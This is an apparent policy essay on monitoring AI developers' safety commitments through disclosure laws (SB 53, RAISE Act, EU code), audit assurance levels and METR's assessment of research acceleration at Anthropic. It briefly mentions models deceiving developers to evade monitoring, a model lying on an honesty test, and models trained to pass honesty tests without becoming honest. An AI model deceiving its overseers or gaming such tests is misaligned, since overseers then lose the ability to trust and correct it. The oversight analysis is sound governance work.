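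A company's silence is much weaker evidence about its security or the information it shares with governments. It may need to keep its defences secret, and it may not have permission to reveal what it told a government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored a point for sharing information with the government, because of their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, but another company could have shared just as much without saying so.

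If a company promised openness but disclosed nothing, we can conclude only that it broke that promise. For example, Mistral's missing safety framework doesn't show whether the company tests its models carefully. A tracker should record the missing framework as a violation and the quality of the testing as unknown. It should also check a Chinese company's Chinese-language disclosures before concluding that the company disclosed nothing.

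Companies can make their commitments easier to check. Anthropic has a page that lists its voluntary commitments beside the actions it has taken on each. Wang and colleagues recommend that other companies do the same, though they don't treat the page as proof that Anthropic kept its commitments. They also suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment. Readers could then see which commitments a company had left out, instead of searching hundreds of documents and wondering whether the evidence was somewhere else.

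People who run trackers also have to consider how companies will respond to their scores. Giving zero points for missing evidence makes practical sense, because companies would otherwise have less reason to publish anything. Violation lists instead give companies a reason to withhold bad results. If xAI had left out its result on the lying test, it might have lost a little credit for transparency but avoided the accusation that it broke its own limit. To discourage this, they could treat a missing result as seriously as a failed test whenever a company had promised to publish it.

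## Do disclosure laws and outside audits close the gaps?

Laws in California, New York and the European Union require some AI developers to write down how they manage severe risks. These laws turn certain voluntary promises into duties and give officials information that trackers can't get. They help the public much less, and they leave out many of the developers that trackers miss.

### California's SB 53

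SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and divides developers by computing power and revenue. GovBuddy's *SB 53*, which gives the full text, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside testing, the security of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. After a material change, the company has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. With each new or substantially modified model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results.

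Other information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the office will produce a yearly report on incidents that contains only anonymous, combined information.

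A large developer that breaks these rules, or its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue, so The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law over GPT-5.3-Codex but couldn't take the company to court.

The law does the most to close the gap for large companies that promise nothing, because they can no longer avoid criticism by not publishing a framework. It also makes changes easier to monitor, since companies have to explain their revisions. But it doesn't require them to keep old versions online, so someone still has to save copies.

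The law does less when a company changes its practice without changing the text of its commitments. For example, each company describes in its framework how it decides whether a modified model needs a new report. In a dispute like the one over Google's Deep Think update, whether a new report was needed could therefore depend on a test that Google wrote.

The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The break-in at Hugging Face caused no known injuries, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the incident fitted another category. The closest category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but it excludes such behaviour in tests designed to produce it.

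### New York's RAISE Act and the EU code

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Polk writes that frontier developers will have to file disclosures, publish risk management documents and report safety incidents, with the heaviest duties on large developers. The final version is close to California's law. It uses the same $500 million revenue threshold and cuts the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

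The main difference is that New York has given a regulator more power to develop the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the broad powers of the state's Department of Financial Services to write and enforce rules. Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a new office in the department will do this work. If a tracker reveals a gap in companies' disclosures, the office might be able to close it without a new law.

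The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Signatories use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which applies to anyone offering such a model in the EU. The code's safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue.

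Signatories of the code give the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each covered model, but they publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. This could make a company look less careful than it is. Mistral promised a framework at Seoul and never published one. Because it signed the code, it may have given the AI Office a similar one, but the people who run trackers would have no way to know.

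| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Who has the most duties | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers above $500 million in revenue | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| What the public gets | Framework, justified changes, a report with each model | Risk management documents | Summaries, where necessary |
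| What the regulator gets | Summaries of internal-use risks, incident reports | Disclosure filings, incident reports | Full frameworks, model reports, incident reports |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company with a turnover of $50 billion would face a maximum EU fine of $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. In the two American states, bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably worry such a company more than the penalty.

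### Which developers the laws leave out

California law places only light duties on a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue. With each new model, the company must publish a contact method, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. The public can't learn from this whether the model can help someone make a weapon. The company must also report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But a developer this size that ignored these duties wouldn't face the law's $1 million penalty, which applies only to large frontier developers.

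A revenue threshold is especially likely to miss a research lab. If Safe Superintelligence trained an enormous model but sold nothing and kept the model in-house, it would not have to publish a framework. It would not have to publish a transparency report either, because that duty begins when a developer makes a model available to others.

Reflection AI's open-weight model Beam probably falls below the computing threshold as well. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, or small piece of text. Beam has about 23 billion active parameters, so it would reach 10^26 operations after:

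10^26 / (6 × 23 billion) ≈ 725 trillion tokens

Developers of large open-weight models have usually reported training on tens of trillions of tokens. Later training also counts towards the threshold, but Reflection would have needed an extraordinary amount to reach it. The EU's threshold corresponds to about 72 trillion tokens, which is close enough to the usual range that an outsider can't be sure whether Reflection crossed it.

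California's definitions don't depend on where a developer is based, so they could cover a Chinese company. But if a company doesn't disclose how much computing power it used, the people who run trackers can't tell whether it has broken the law or was never subject to it.

California's legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in future. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology will recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, and it must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists changes that legislators made to the bill to satisfy opponents, such as covering fewer companies by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also made assessments of internal use confidential and removed a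 requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030.

### Anthropic's two documents

To comply with SB 53, Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework, a second safety document in addition to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic writes that the framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and the risks of sabotage by AI and loss of control over it. The framework also describes how the company tests models, protects their weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic keeps the older policy as a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be.

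Anthropic's voluntary policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives trackers more to check than its compliance framework does. It has sections on regular risk reports, outside review of those reports, a safety roadmap and commitments that depend on what competitors do. But California's penalties for breaking a framework apply to the one a company adopted under the law, which for Anthropic is the compliance framework. If Anthropic skipped an outside review that it had promised only in the voluntary policy, it would break a promise but probably wouldn't violate that part of the law. The law's ban on misleading statements is broader and could apply to statements in either document.

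A tracker therefore has to cover both Anthropic's voluntary policy and its compliance framework. Anthropic published five versions of the voluntary policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and a tracker that covered only the framework could have missed all of them. The framework also needs tracking because changes to it can affect what the state can enforce. Recording which document contains each promise would help readers see when Anthropic moves a promise from the enforceable framework to the voluntary policy.

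There is a reasonable argument for having two documents. If every ambitious promise became enforceable, a careful company would have a reason to promise less. A separate voluntary policy lets Anthropic try stricter rules without risking a penalty each time one proves unworkable. But a reader can easily mistake a voluntary promise for a legal duty.

### Four levels of audit

Trackers can't see what companies send to regulators, and a regulator that receives only a summary may be unable to verify it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine confidential records and systems, then publish conclusions that others can rely on. It describes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

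| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal information, the company's written statements | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least months | Key systems in more depth, internal safety documents, records of decisions, staff from several departments | Early to mid-2026 |
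| AAL-3, high | Several years | The inner workings of all models, and any area of concern | Not yet possible |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All systems, computing hardware and governance, in enough depth to detect active deception | Not yet possible |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and, soon, AAL-2 for the leading companies. Audits at these levels can find mistakes but are less likely to uncover deliberate deception, so the public would still have to trust that companies weren't hiding anything important.

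The proposal addresses several gaps in document-based monitoring. Brundage and colleagues warn that accurate findings about one system can give a wrong picture of the company as a whole. An auditor might approve a company's main product while the company uses a riskier model internally, or test a version with different filters from the one customers use. A company may also protect its model weights poorly even if its public service is secure. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend auditing the whole company, and withdrawing a conclusion automatically when the facts behind it change.

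Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations, such as METR and SaferAI, that assess AI companies and could gain work if audits became common. But to guard against conflicts of interest, the paper proposes that auditors disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs, and that a separate body oversee them.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

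METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is a recent test of privileged access. It examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

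METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement, from Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index, was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

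A doubling in the rate of progress matters because Anthropic's voluntary policy sets a threshold there. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

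METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, and that the public report had understated the acceleration. The public report's wording may have been literally correct, since 1.97 is less than 2, but the measurements were far too imprecise to separate those numbers. A reader of the public report would have recorded that the threshold had not been reached, although the private version expressed real doubt.

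Anthropic had told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 6 November, Cotra argued that it had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but didn't contribute to the assessment or see the unredacted version. On 10 November, Anthropic amended its securities filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. METR's findings may have prompted the change, but the dates alone don't prove it.

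### What the redactions hid

Readers can't check METR's conclusions well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace could help others do the same. But outsiders can't judge whether each redaction was necessary.

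Redactions don't always matter this much. METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models and found the redactions justified on balance. The evidence about research speed was more commercially sensitive, and the public would also need it to dispute METR's interpretation. METR acknowledges that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The public record was of some use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that one of Anthropic's system cards had already implied an acceleration of about 1.7. Including recent internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9, a modest change given the uncertainty. Privileged access added more on other questions, such as when staff began using an unreleased model and how much of the acceleration came from AI. Mowshowitz regrets that Anthropic also redacted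 METR's analysis of what might slow progress.

METR's access had limits too. According to Brinsa, Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models or get a chance to. The assessment resembles AAL-2 in its length and its use of documents and interviews, but it covered one question about research speed and wasn't an audit of the whole company. Another team would need Anthropic's agreement to repeat it.

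Outside auditors also have access to very few companies. METR lists pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, five large American firms that trackers already follow. Giving METR access can make a company look worse. We know that Anthropic's public and private reports differ because Anthropic shared both. A company that refuses access may have a wider gap that nobody outside can see.

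### Employees and subpoenas

Employees can report a problem without waiting for their company to invite an auditor. Under SB 53, frontier developers may not prevent certain employees from reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company, or retaliate against them for doing so. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who reported a problem monthly updates. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

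SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, although contractors may do some of the testing. Other employees still have the state's general whistleblower protections for reporting violations of law. SB 53 also doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist or a tracker. If a current safety employee wanted to contact the Attorney General, the law would void the worst effects of an agreement like OpenAI's old exit papers, but it doesn't ban agreements never to criticise a company in public.

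Trackers will learn little from these reports directly. Starting in January 2027, the Attorney General will produce a yearly summary of anonymous, combined information. An increase in reports could mean that companies are behaving worse or that employees are less afraid to speak up.

Regulators can also demand documents. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. The subpoenas reportedly sought records of safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC was demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives.

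The FTC was using its power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which doesn't depend on how much computing power a company uses or whether it earns $500 million, so the agency could reach a smaller American developer that SB 53 leaves out. A company that publishes a promise and secretly breaks it may be deceiving its customers. A deception case is much harder against a company that promised nothing, though the FTC could still argue that the company's conduct was unfair. Unlike METR, the FTC doesn't need a company's permission to investigate, but the public may never see what it finds.

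### What if the company wrote the rules?

Audits and laws that check a company against its own rules prove little if the rules are weak. An auditor who checked a model against xAI's limit on lying, for example, could accurately report that xAI had kept its promise even if the model lied on almost half the test questions.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes SB 53 as a light-touch law that sets no particular standards for what companies disclose. Companies have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The law may even encourage them to write weak rules for themselves, because they can face penalties for breaking a strict limit but are much harder to sue over a vague one.

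But fixed rules also have problems. An honesty test that suits chatbots may not suit coding models, and companies could train their models to pass it without making them more honest. Fixed rules can also become outdated, as California's computing threshold could, because developers keep finding ways to build capable models with less computing power.

For these reasons, a company should probably have some freedom over its tests and thresholds, as long as someone independent can publicly call them inadequate. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge companies against regulations and industry best practice as well as their own policies, and to choose some of the measures themselves. METR has shown that a reviewer can do more than check whether a company published its report. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded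 that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its models, which METR considered too small and too crudely worded to reveal much about the overall risk.
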